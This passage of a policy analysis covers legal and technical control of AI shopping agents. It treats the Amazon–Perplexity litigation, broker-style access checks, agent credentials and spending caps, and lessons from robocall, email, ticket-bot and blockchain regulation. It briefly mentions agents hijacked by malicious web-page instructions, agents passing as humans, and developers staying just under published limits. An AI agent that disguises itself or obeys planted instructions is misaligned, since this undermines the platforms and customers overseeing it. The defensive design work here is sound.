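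The dispute was over whether Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, or only the customer's, to enter customer accounts. In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney sided with Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. Chesney ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems while the case continued and to destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold before it took effect.

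On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order because Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. The federal law applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read this to cover people and companies but not software, so they treated the Assistant as a tool that someone had to be using. Because Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's directly, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing the store. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

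Civil-liberties groups, including the Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. The digital-rights group EFF called the result legally and technically correct, because users operate the tool.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex's summary (2026). The argument resembles Kraakman's reasoning about gatekeepers and the SEC's reasons for choosing brokers. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

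Amazon then filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied on contract law instead of hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers. The appeals ruling depended heavily on which computers had contacted Amazon, so new evidence about those contacts could change the result.

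### What remains of the right to refuse

The Ninth Circuit did not order Amazon to admit the Assistant, which Amazon can still block by technical means. The judges noted that Amazon can also still regulate access through its terms of service. But on these facts, a law that carries criminal penalties is no longer available to Amazon against a company that disguises its agent. If Perplexity did get past the August 2025 barrier within a day, a technical block alone gives a platform little control.

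Contract law can be a serious alternative. Ropes & Gray point to the case of hiQ Labs, which copied public profiles from LinkedIn. hiQ won on the hacking law at the Ninth Circuit in 2022. Later that year a lower court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

However, a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Amazon's customers have accepted its conditions, but Amazon may have to prove that Perplexity also accepted them, or that Perplexity wrongfully led customers to break them. In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now pursue the users. That would be bad for safety, because a shopper who asks an agent to find batteries cannot inspect its code or change how it logs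 in, while the agent's maker can do both.

Goldman sees a good case on each side. If websites can turn any condition into a legal barrier, people might have to check the terms of every site before visiting it. But Amazon had clearly refused these agents, and website owners need a right to refuse access so they can fend off attacks. Goldman expects owners to claim more than they need once the law backs them.

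The ruling is also narrow. The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. A court might rule differently on an agent that is built differently. Meta's shopping agent, Muse, runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). If that machine contacts Amazon directly, a court could more easily decide that Meta is the one accessing the store.

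Liability that depends on where the software runs could give developers a reason to send every request through the customer's own device, where a platform has the most trouble telling an agent from a person. The SEC closed a comparable gap in its draft rule that would have let hedge funds escape the rule by subscribing directly to a private trading system. Legislators could close this one by defining an agent by what it does, regardless of where its software runs.

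Even a complete victory for Amazon would not have given it a broker's role. A broker must refuse certain orders, even profitable ones, and regulators can punish it if it doesn't. Amazon was defending a right to refuse any agent it chose. Winning would have given it no duty to check the agents it admitted and no new responsibility for what they did. To make platforms work like brokers, legislators would have to create that duty and also limit the platforms' freedom to refuse agents.

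### Safety as a reason to exclude rivals

Limits matter because a platform can profit from keeping agents out. TechSpot reported that Amazon earned about $68 billion from advertising in 2025, roughly a tenth of its revenue. An agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product is unlikely to be influenced by a sponsored listing. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition, promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). The court gave this side of the argument some weight, saying that banning the Assistant "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

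Amazon's decision to block Muse, Meta's AI agent, shows how hard it can be to separate a platform's motives. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. According to several news reports collected by Constantin, Amazon said that Meta had not told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that it seemed to capture and store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said that passwords went into secure storage and that the agent could not see them. Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages.

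The complaint about login details concerns security, and an independent examiner could find out which company is right. Identifying agents also has a plausible safety purpose, since a platform cannot apply special limits to agents it cannot recognise. The complaint about personalised pages is a much weaker safety argument. Some customers may get less suitable results without those pages, but Amazon also loses a chance to influence what they buy.

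Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying that such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison works well for a restaurant with many others nearby, but is less convincing for a marketplace so large that agents would be far less useful to shoppers without access to it. According to TechSpot, Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, so it has not singled out one competitor. But a rule that excludes every outside agent could still favour Amazon's own.

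Financial law already limits an exchange's power to choose its members. MiFID II requires regulated markets to base access on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory rules. The US Securities Exchange Act prohibits exchange rules that discriminate unfairly between brokers or between customers. Under these laws, an exchange can refuse a firm for failing its technical tests, but not simply for competing with a favoured member.

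Legislators could put a similar non-discrimination duty on the largest platforms and require them to publish their admission rules. The rules might require every agent to identify itself, keep passwords out of the model's reach, request no more than 30 pages a minute, and ask the customer to approve any purchase above $200. The platform's own agent would have to meet the same conditions. A company whose agent was refused would receive written reasons and could appeal to a regulator. Amazon could then refuse Muse if an examiner found that it exposed passwords, but not because it skipped the personalised pages.

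A platform might still write rules that look neutral but hurt only its rivals. For instance, it could require every agent to show the customer all sponsored listings, without disadvantaging its own agent. The regulator could ask the platform to name the harm each rule prevents and explain why a narrower rule would not work. A narrower rule would often be enough. For example, a retailer worried about agents buying 500 games consoles could limit consoles per account instead of banning agents.

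Dishonest developers can also learn from published rules what to avoid. If the limit is 30 requests a minute, they can set an agent to make 29, or spread its requests over several accounts. Platforms could keep some of their detection methods secret and show them only to the regulator, though a rejected company would then find it harder to challenge a decision.

A platform with a duty to admit agents must still be able to act quickly when an agent goes wrong. EU trading venues can suspend a member on their own initiative, and a platform could have the same power over an agent. The platform might have two working days to explain the suspension to the agent's maker and the regulator, and would have to restore access if the regulator rejected its reasons.

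## Writing access checks for AI agents

If legislators made card issuers, banks and large platforms responsible for the agents they let in, these access providers would need a procedure for handling an agent's actions, much as a broker-dealer needs one for orders. The table shows a draft procedure in five steps, with the closest trading rule for each.

| Step | What the access provider must do | Closest trading rule |
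|---|---|---|
| Identify | Link each action to an agent, the firm that runs it and the person who authorised it | Member codes and algorithm identifiers |
| Set limits | Cap single actions and running totals, and let nobody else raise its caps | Credit limits under the broker's exclusive control |
| Check | Compare each action with the limits before it takes effect, and hold doubtful ones for review | Hard and soft blocks |
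| Keep records | Store each request, the authority behind it and the provider's decision, including refusals | Order records under RTS 6 |
| Stop | Block new actions at once and cancel those still pending | Kill functionality |

The procedure would apply to actions that spend money, change an account or contact people. An agent that only reads public pages could skip it.

### Identifying the agent

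Websites have no identifier as reliable as an exchange's member codes. A program can give any name it likes when it requests a page, and unrelated programs often share an internet address.

Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, uses digital signatures instead. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, released the current draft in September. As Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, the agent's operator creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other online. The agent signs each request with the secret key and includes the web address of the published key. The site fetches the published key to check the signature.

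A valid signature shows only that the sender holds a key published at that address, not who runs the agent, whether the agent is honest or whether anyone authorised the request. If a site blocks an agent, its operator can publish a new key at a new address and return unrecognised. An exchange member cannot do that, because the exchange assigns the codes. Meunier and Major accept this weakness because they designed the protocol for honest programs that want sites to recognise them.

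The draft requires the signature to cover the site's address but not the request's content. Someone who copied a signed request could therefore attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expired, and the draft recommends an expiry of up to 24 hours. That may be tolerable for reading pages, but for a purchase, an access provider should require a signature that covers the content, expires within minutes and works only once.

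Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay build on Web Bot Auth and add the registration it lacks. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that each agent must register with the card network, which lists its key in a directory. A signed request states whether the agent is browsing or paying and includes a number that the agent may use only once. Cloudflare, the internet infrastructure company that worked with both networks, can check all this for the merchant. A card network that removed an agent from its directory would be using some of the power an exchange has over its members, although the agent could still visit shops that admit unregistered agents.

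Large companies have begun to sign their agents' requests. OpenAI signs those from ChatGPT's agent, Shopify announced in May 2026 that it signs its own, and Google began in June, according to the security vendor CHEQ. Common rules for what an agent may do are less advanced. In April the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that writes login standards, set up a working group on agents and accepted proposals from Google and Mastercard as starting points.

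### Showing who gave permission

An access check needs separate proof of the customer's permission, but many agents log in as the customer. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends giving the agent a credential that names both the customer and the agent.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a credential, made of three signed pieces of data called tokens. The first identifies the customer and comes from an identity provider, such as a company whose accounts people use to log in to other sites. The second describes the agent. The customer signs the third, the delegation token, which links the other two. It can state what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where a site can check whether the customer has withdrawn it.

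Suppose a customer wants an agent to book a holiday for up to $1,500. The customer logs in with the identity provider, registers the agent there and signs a delegation token containing the limit. The booking site checks the tokens and charges a card it already has on file. The agent never sees the card number, and the site refuses a $1,600 booking even if instructions on a malicious web page led the agent to attempt it.

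Unlike trading identifiers, the credential can also describe what an agent cannot do. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that reads text but cannot watch video. It logs in with the doctor's ordinary credentials and recommends a diagnosis without seeing a specialist's video assessment. The doctor overlooks the standard warning that some information went unused. If the credential had stated the limitation, the patient portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

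Someone can still copy a credential. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that a copied key is indistinguishable from the original, and that a site cannot recognise an agent by its behaviour because the same agent may act differently each time. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a plain script with no language model can also use an agent's credential. The trading rules suggest a way round both problems. A broker is responsible for every order under its identifier, whether a program or a person produced it. An access provider could likewise hold the registered operator responsible for everything signed with the operator's key, without establishing what software was acting.

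Agents that carry no credential are a bigger gap. Fortune (2026) reported that bot detection measures only traffic that announces itself or matches a known pattern, and that some AI browsers imitate people. A provider cannot demand identification from a visitor it takes for a person. But it can apply its spending caps to the whole account, so that an agent using the customer's password is subject to the same caps as the customer.

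Providers can also reward agents that identify themselves. Shopify gives signed agents higher rate limits, according to CHEQ. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose separate channels for agents, with simpler pages and fewer restrictions than people get. They think providers may need to act soon, because once agents can handle ordinary websites well, they will have less reason to use a special channel.

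### Proving authority without giving a name

If every agent carried its user's name, a person who sent one to look up a divorce lawyer or a medical condition would leave a record at each site it visited. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could threaten people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. Criminals could also use leaked records to find agents and users worth attacking.

One reply is to let an intermediary hold the name. Chan and colleagues compare this kind of link to a car's number plate, which leads to the driver only through a registry. The site would see a code, and the intermediary would reveal the name only when a court or regulator had grounds to ask. European trading rules already accept something similar. A broker must be able to tell its customer's clients apart but need not know who they are.

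*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) goes further, describing a system in which no site can link a request to a particular agent. The agent's operator first registers with an organisation that vets it, for instance by confirming that the operator is a real company. When the agent visits a site, it proves that the organisation has approved it and that it has not already used this approval there during the current period. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that these two claims are true. The site then issues a credential good for a fixed number of requests.

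This lets a site limit how much each agent does without knowing which agent it is, but the site cannot ban a particular agent or audit its behaviour. An operator may also be able to collect several credentials if registration is cheap and vetting is lax. The draft is at an early stage, and Rescorla and Barnes say it has not yet had much security analysis.

The vetting could start from an official identity document. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes using the digital identity wallets that EU law requires member states to offer. A person would show the wallet once to an issuer and receive a limited number of anonymous tokens. An agent could use its owner's tokens, which would show each site only that some person vouched for the visit. Without the limit, one person could vouch for a million agents. The limit is not yet dependable, because it needs wallets that restrict each person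 to one pseudonym at the issuer. People could also rent out their tokens.

The IETF's working group is considering both approaches and scheduled 40 minutes for each at its July meeting (IETF, 2026). An access regime could also use both. Anonymous credentials suit an agent that reads pages, where the main danger is too many requests. They are a poor choice for an agent that moves money, because investigators may need to find whoever is responsible. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan (2024) likewise thought the case for identifiers was strongest where AI systems make financial transactions or contact people. For payments, the card issuer already knows the customer, so the merchant can accept proof of the agent's authority without a name.

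### Limits on spending

Spending limits carry over from trading to AI agents almost unchanged. Suppose an agent has to buy one $40 software licence, but a fault makes it keep buying more at a rate of five a second. In two minutes it would make 600 purchases worth $24,000. A $200 cap on each purchase would never trigger, but a $1,000 cap on the total would stop the agent after 25 purchases, in five seconds. A cumulative limit would also have stopped the SEC's program that could send $720 million of small orders.

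The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google started, supports both kinds of cap. Its *Payment Mandate* defines an "amount range" for a single payment and a "budget" for all payments under one authorisation. To apply a budget, the firm checking the payment adds the new amount to what the agent has already spent and refuses the payment if the total is over the maximum. The customer can also limit how many payments the agent makes and which merchants it pays.

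An agent can exceed its budget if several purchases arrive together. Suppose it has spent $960 of its $1,000 and sends ten $40 purchases at once. If the system updates the total only after each payment finishes, all ten checks use the $960 total and pass, and the agent spends $1,360. One remedy, described in *Provable Authority* (2026), is to reserve the money in one indivisible step before releasing a credential that works for a single purchase. The first purchase then reserves the last $40 and the other nine fail. For much the same reason, the SEC requires brokers to count orders when they send them.

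The total also has to include all spending under the customer's authority. If an agent divides its work among five sub-agents and each has its own $1,000 cap, together they can spend $5,000. Chan and colleagues suggest identifiers that link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which would let a provider apply one shared cap. A customer with cards from three banks would still have three separate caps, just as a trader with three brokers does.

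The SEC's ban on customers raising their own credit limits needs some adapting for AI agents. In AP2, the customer chooses the limits and approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen meant to obtain informed consent. This protects customers from their agents, but a careless customer could approve a budget of $1 million. The card issuer should therefore set a ceiling and let the customer choose any limit below it. Raising either limit should require a confirmation that the agent cannot give, such as a fingerprint on the customer's phone.

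Price checks are harder to apply to AI agents' purchases. A broker can compare an order with the current market price, but many products have no such price. An agent that pays $180 for a $40 cable would stay within both caps. A card issuer usually sees the amount and the merchant, not the item, so the shopping service or the customer would have to check whether the price is reasonable.

### Actions without a common unit

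A computer can add up purchases because each has a price in dollars, but messages, posts and code changes have no such unit. An agent might send 500 harmless meeting reminders, or one email that persuades an accountant to pay a criminal. A code change that reformats 10,000 lines may have no effect on a program, while a change to one line could delete a company's customer records. A cap on the number of messages or changed lines would block the harmless work and allow the harmful email and code change.

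The harm also depends on context. For example, an emailed invoice may be honest or fraudulent. Similarly, under Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, one of the proposals before the FIDO Alliance, computers can hold a shopping agent to a $100 limit but not to "comfortable shoes". According to a copy of the proposal's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, computers can enforce its numerical constraints, but its descriptive fields only provide context.

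Fixed rules can still check for things that tend to accompany harm. An email provider could hold a message if an agent sends it to more than 50 people, or if it contains bank details and goes to someone the customer has never written to. A code-hosting service could let agents edit a test copy of a program freely and require approval for changes to the live version. These rules are crude, and fraudsters can learn to stay within them.

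A provider can also check combinations of actions. An agent may have good reasons to read a confidential file and to email a stranger, but it should rarely email a stranger right after reading the file. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a history of each session and rejects forbidden combinations. This resembles surveillance for spoofing, except that the system can refuse the last step before it happens. However, the provider must see every step. An email company will not know that the agent has just read a confidential file on another company's server.

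### Rules, models and people

When fixed rules cannot determine whether to allow an action, a provider can have a second AI model review it or a person approve it. South and colleagues compared rules, plain-language instructions to a model and human approval, but did not measure error rates.

| Method | Errors | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Applies the same test every time, but misses harm that nobody wrote a rule for | Almost nothing per action, plus the work of writing and updating rules | Usually well under a second |
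| Review by another model | Can take account of meaning, but misses some harm, blocks some harmless actions and may fall for deceptive text | A model run for each action | Often seconds |
| Human approval | Can use knowledge that the software lacks, but gets careless when requests are frequent | Staff time or the customer's attention | Minutes, or hours if nobody is available |

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) makes the strongest case for fixed rules. It proposes translating a firm's written policies into mathematical statements and blocking any action that a computer cannot prove complies with them. In Amazon's tests, a similar kind of check took about 5 microseconds, which is fast enough for most uses. Rashie argues that a model used as a filter could never satisfy the SEC's market access rule, because even one that blocked 99.9 percent of bad trades would let some through.

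That goes too far, because the SEC asks only for controls that are "reasonably designed", and a broker can have exclusive control of a filter that sometimes errs. A proof also shows only that an action fits the rule as written, so if the policy was translated incorrectly, the computer will approve the same bad actions every time. Rashie is right, though, to prefer the fixed rule for a numerical limit, since checking whether $1,040 is more than $1,000 doesn't require a language model.

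Model review is most useful for reducing what people have to read. Suppose agents send 10,000 messages a day through an email provider, and 10 of them are fraudulent. A reviewing model that catches 90 percent of the fraud and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest messages will flag 9 fraudulent messages and about 100 honest ones, and miss 1 fraudulent message. At 30 seconds per message, a person could read the flagged messages in about 55 minutes, while reading all 10,000 would take about 83 hours.

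Only about one flagged message in twelve would be fraudulent, so closing accounts based on the model's flags alone would be a mistake. The person reviewing the flagged messages may also grow careless, as Citigroup's traders did. The provider could add a few known frauds to the queue each week and see how many the reviewer catches.

South and colleagues recommend basing access checks on fixed rules about which files, accounts and services an agent can reach, and asking for approval only in rare or sensitive cases. A customer could write "work on Project Alpha but stay out of the finance folders", and a model would turn this into a list of folders for the customer to correct. The list would still apply if someone later tricked the agent, just as a broker's checks apply whatever a customer's program does.

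### Keeping records

A broker's records show each order and who or what produced it. For each action, an access provider would similarly need to record the signed request, the credential behind it, the result of every check and the response. It should keep refusals too, because they show whether the limits are too tight and which agents repeatedly hit them.

AP2 already covers part of this for payments. Its specification requires the merchant's payment processor to return a signed receipt whether it accepts or rejects a payment. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* also describes sending one authorisation for the goods to the merchant and another for the payment to the payment firms. The card issuer can therefore settle a dispute about the amount without routinely receiving a list of the goods. These records provide evidence about who was at fault, but legislators or the card networks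 would still have to decide who pays.

Agent operators keep their own logs, so a dishonest operator could alter them. *VET Your Agent* (2025) proposes attaching a cryptographic proof to each exchange between an agent and a website, which requires no change to the site. An outsider can use the proof to confirm that the site gave a particular response to a particular request, but not to learn why the agent made the request.

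It is harder to establish why an agent acted as it did than to explain the orders of most trading programs. An investigator can usually rerun a trading program on the same data and expect the same orders, but an agent may do something different the second time. The operator should therefore keep the customer's instructions, the text the agent read and the model version. The access provider should not hold these records, because they may include private letters or medical details. The provider could instead keep a digital fingerprint of the operator's log, which would reveal later tampering but not the log's contents.

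Regulators could also use the records to count what agents do. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested that statistics based on agent identifiers could show how much agents operate in high-risk settings.

### Revoking a credential

An access provider can stop an agent by refusing its credential, and should be able to do so without first proving a fault. The customer can also withdraw permission, but this works only once the withdrawal reaches the sites that accept the credential. A site that checks for withdrawals once an hour might keep accepting the agent for almost an hour. At five $40 purchases a second, an agent without a cap on total spending could spend almost $720,000 in that time. Credentials that expire after five minutes would shorten the delay even at sites that never check for withdrawals, though the agent would have to keep renewing them.

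Revoking an agent's credential does not cancel tasks the agent has already handed to other services. Suppose an agent asks a mailing company in the afternoon to send 500 emails at midnight, and the customer revokes the agent's credential at six in the evening. The emails still go out, because the mailing company has already accepted the job and has no need to check the credential again. A trading firm that disconnects can also leave orders behind, but it knows which venues hold them and can ask each one to cancel. An agent's tasks may be spread over a dozen services that are not required to cancel them.

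The regime would therefore need a duty that trading rules lack. Any service that accepted a task from a registered agent would have to record which credential authorised the task, pass that reference to any other service it used, and, when told that the credential had ended, cancel unfinished work and confirm the cancellation. The credential could bar the agent from giving work to services that had not agreed to these terms. That restriction would keep agents from using many useful services at first, so legislators might start with bulk messages and payments.

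Revoking access is harder when customers share an agent. If two customers use the same booking agent and one withdraws permission, the agent should still be able to work for the other. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme called VERA that allows this by letting a shared agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. But unless the agent also ties each task to a particular permission, it could finish the first customer's booking with access it retains through the second.

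A provider may need to stop many agents at once, for example if malicious instructions are spreading from one to another. Chan and colleagues point out that a provider with a separate channel for agents could close it and leave people's access open. Closing the channel would not stop agents that were passing for people.

A shop can refund a purchase, but some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone once they take effect. Access providers could hold bulk messages and large deletions for ten minutes before carrying them out, which would leave time to cancel them if someone stops the agent. A delay that long would ruin many stock orders, but few people would mind receiving a newsletter ten minutes late.

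## How access rules fared on other open networks

Phone companies, email providers, ticket sellers and cryptocurrency networks have all tried to control large volumes of cheap automated traffic at the point of entry. Almost anyone can join these networks, so they are a better guide than the stock market to what access checks could do about AI agents.

### Robocalls

A robocall is an automated phone call that usually plays a recorded message. Some are useful, such as appointment reminders, but many are telemarketing or fraud. Fraudsters used to hide by displaying someone else's number, which is called "spoofing". The US Congress passed a law against robocalls in 2019, and phone companies had to begin authenticating calls in 2021.

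Phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN to verify caller ID. The company that puts a call on the network attaches a digital signature, which identifies the company and gives the call one of three ratings. An A means the company knows the caller and knows that the caller may use the number shown. A B means it knows the caller but not whether the caller may use the number. A C means it knows neither. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the rating to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

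The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, keeps a database in which phone companies must describe what they do about robocalls. Companies may accept calls only from others in the database, so the FCC can cut a company off by removing it, much as an exchange can expel a member. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) counted 10,872 companies in the database in April.

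Foreign calls enter through gateway providers, the US companies that receive them directly from abroad. If a call displays a US number and arrives unsigned, the gateway provider must sign it before passing it on over an internet-based network. Like every phone company, it must also take reasonable steps to ensure that no company sends it large numbers of illegal calls.

These measures have barely changed the number of robocalls. Americans have received between 50 and 55 billion a year for five years, according to Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing*, which uses counts from the call-blocking company YouMail. Telemarketing and scam calls averaged 2.14 billion a month in 2024 and 2.56 billion in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than in 2019, according to *Ringing in Our Fears 2025*, a report by Murray, Tracy and Mela (2025) for the consumer group PIRG.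 In July 2026 there were 2.13 billion, according to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026). That is about a sixth below the 2025 average but almost the same as the 2024 average.

These totals do not prove that the law achieved nothing, because nobody knows how many calls there would have been without it. *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), by TransNexus, which sells authentication software, found that robocalls made up 1.6 percent of calls rated A and 7.8 percent of calls rated C, so the ratings do contain some information. But only 54.8 percent of calls, a record high, arrived with a signature.

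### How robocallers got round the rules

Scammers began using real numbers once spoofing became harder, according to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Formella Pushes Federal Government to Further Crackdown on Illegal Robocalls*, 2026). A scammer with a real number can get an A rating from a lenient phone company. TransNexus found that the ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among the calls they signed gave an A to 71 percent of their calls. One firm told the FCC that the companies where calls originate earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity".

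Calls also lose their signatures when they cross older phone networks, because signatures work only on internet-based ones. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected that some companies were routing calls this way to hide which ones they had signed.

Many scammers avoid the gateway providers by setting up phone companies inside the United States. Banking groups told the FCC that most illegal calls start at such companies, and that a second call then connects the person who answers to a scammer overseas. The SEC had to close one way around its rules, for subscribers to alternative trading systems, but a robocaller can create a new one by founding a company.

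The FCC has removed more than 1,400 companies from its database since January 2025 (Keith, 2026, *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*). That total overstates enforcement against robocallers, because the FCC cut off 1,388 companies in August 2025 for deficient filings, according to Murray and colleagues.

The eight companies in Keith's report lost access in November 2026 for a more serious reason. They had ignored several requests from investigators, who trace a suspicious call by asking each company along its route where the call came from. Companies must answer within 24 hours. Once the eight lost access, other companies had two days to block all their traffic. Later that month the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

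In May the FCC had also proposed much stricter checks between phone companies. Before accepting another company's calls, a phone company would have to find out who owned it, where it really operated and whether regulators had investigated it. Checking phone companies is more practical than checking every caller, because the United States has fewer than 11,000 phone companies but 471 million phone connections. The conferencing company ZipDX told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it had analysed. Removing those carriers would help a great deal, provided their owners could not return under new names.

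### Bulk email

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring authentication from bulk senders, though no law made them do so. Google defines bulk senders as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. A bulk sender must publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail, sign its messages, and authenticate with the same domain (the part of an address after the @) that the recipient sees. Marketing messages must offer a one-click way to unsubscribe. Google also tells senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent of delivered messages.

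Google reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer email service in May 2025, and Google began rejecting more mail from senders that did not comply that November.

These figures come from Google itself, and they measure unauthenticated mail, not spam. A spammer can buy a domain for a few dollars and authenticate it correctly. Even before the new rules, the internet company Cloudflare found in 2023 that 89 percent of unwanted messages had passed at least one standard authentication check.

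Some spammers send mail from domains with better reputations than their own. In 2024 the security company Guardio described a campaign that had taken over more than 8,000 domains, including those of well-known organisations. Some of these organisations' domain records still pointed to outside domains that had expired. The spammers bought the expired domains and could then send mail that passed authentication as coming from the organisation. Guardio estimated that they sent up to five million messages a day.

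The limit on complaints is therefore probably more useful than authentication alone. Once a sender has to use a domain consistently, Gmail can count the complaints against that domain and reject its mail. A spammer can switch to another domain, but each new one costs money and has no record of good behaviour.

### Ticket bots

A ticket bot is a program that buys tickets faster than people can, usually for resale. The New York attorney general found that one broker bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert in under a minute in 2014. In 2016 Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act, which makes it illegal to bypass the controls that enforce a ticket seller's purchase limits. The act also bans anyone who took part in bypassing those controls, or should have known about it, from selling the resulting tickets.

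The Act mainly bans conduct and does not require ticket sellers to check who is buying, so the authorities usually have to find offenders after the tickets have been sold. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement with the states, brought only five cases in the Act's first nine years.

The first three cases came in January 2021, against New York brokers that had bought more than 150,000 tickets. Their penalties totalled $31 million, but the FTC accepted $3.7 million because they could not pay the rest.

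In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, alleging that it bought at least 379,776 tickets in about 14 months through thousands of Ticketmaster accounts. The FTC says the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six per customer. That averages fewer than six per account, so a check on each account would have found nothing wrong. The company denies using bots.

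A month later the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation. They allege that Ticketmaster knew brokers were exceeding its limits and tolerated this because it also earned fees when they resold the tickets on its site. According to the complaint, an internal review found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts. The companies dispute the claims.

There is no reliable count of bot purchases before and after the Act. Bots were still active in November 2022, when fans and bots sent Ticketmaster 3.5 billion requests during a presale for Taylor Swift's tour, four times its previous peak.

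### Decentralised exchanges

Trading bots do not need a broker on a decentralised exchange, a program that swaps cryptocurrencies on a blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many computers maintain together. Anyone can trade by sending the program a transaction, without a firm's approval.

Blockchain transactions often wait in public before they take effect, and bots can exploit this. Suppose someone offers to buy $10,000 of a token and will accept a price up to 1 percent above the current one. A bot buys the token first, which pushes up the price, and sells right after the victim buys. The victim pays up to $100 too much. Qin, Zhou and Gervais estimated in *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (2021) that bots had made $174 million from such "sandwich attacks" on Ethereum in 32 months.

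A few firms still handle transactions before they take effect. On Ethereum, specialised companies called builders assemble most of the blocks, or batches of transactions, and services called relays pass these blocks to the computers that add them to the record. After the US Treasury imposed sanctions in August 2022 on Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, several builders and relays began refusing transactions that involved it.

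At the peak that November, nearly 80 percent of blocks came through relays that filtered out Tornado Cash transactions. The transactions still got through, but more slowly. *Blockchain Censorship* (Wahrstätter et al., 2023) found that their average wait had risen by 85 percent, from about 16 seconds to 29. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, after an appeals court ruled that it had exceeded its powers.

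Filtering could work better against sandwich attacks, because a bot that misses its victim's block loses its chance. If the builders of 90 percent of blocks refused transactions from both Tornado Cash users and a sandwich bot, a Tornado Cash user would wait ten blocks on average, or about two minutes, while the bot would lose nine attacks in ten. But the bot's owner can create a new address for free, and builders earn money from bots that pay for a good place in a block.

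One company, Jito Labs, did give up such income in March 2024, when it closed its widely used queue for transactions on the Solana blockchain because bots were using it for sandwich attacks. Others then set up private queues. The software company Helius estimated that one bot made about $13 million from sandwich attacks in the month to early January 2025.

Hiding users' transactions from the bots seems more promising than refusing the bots' transactions. Many Ethereum users now send their trades through private channels, which keep them out of public view until they are in a block. According to the data firm EigenPhi, monthly takings from sandwich attacks on Ethereum fell from about $10 million in late 2024 to $2.5 million in October 2025. Private channels are a likely reason for the drop. However, users have to trust whoever runs them.

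### Why email did better

The table compares the four networks.

| Network | Who can refuse | Who pays that firm | Result | Main way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | Every phone company on the route | The first company earns money from the caller | Unwanted calls still near their 2019 level | Real numbers from lenient companies |
| Email | The recipient's email provider | Advertisers or the recipient | 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages at Gmail in 2024 | Newly bought or hijacked domains |
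| Concert tickets | The ticket seller | Buyers, and resellers again on resale | No reliable count | Thousands of accounts |
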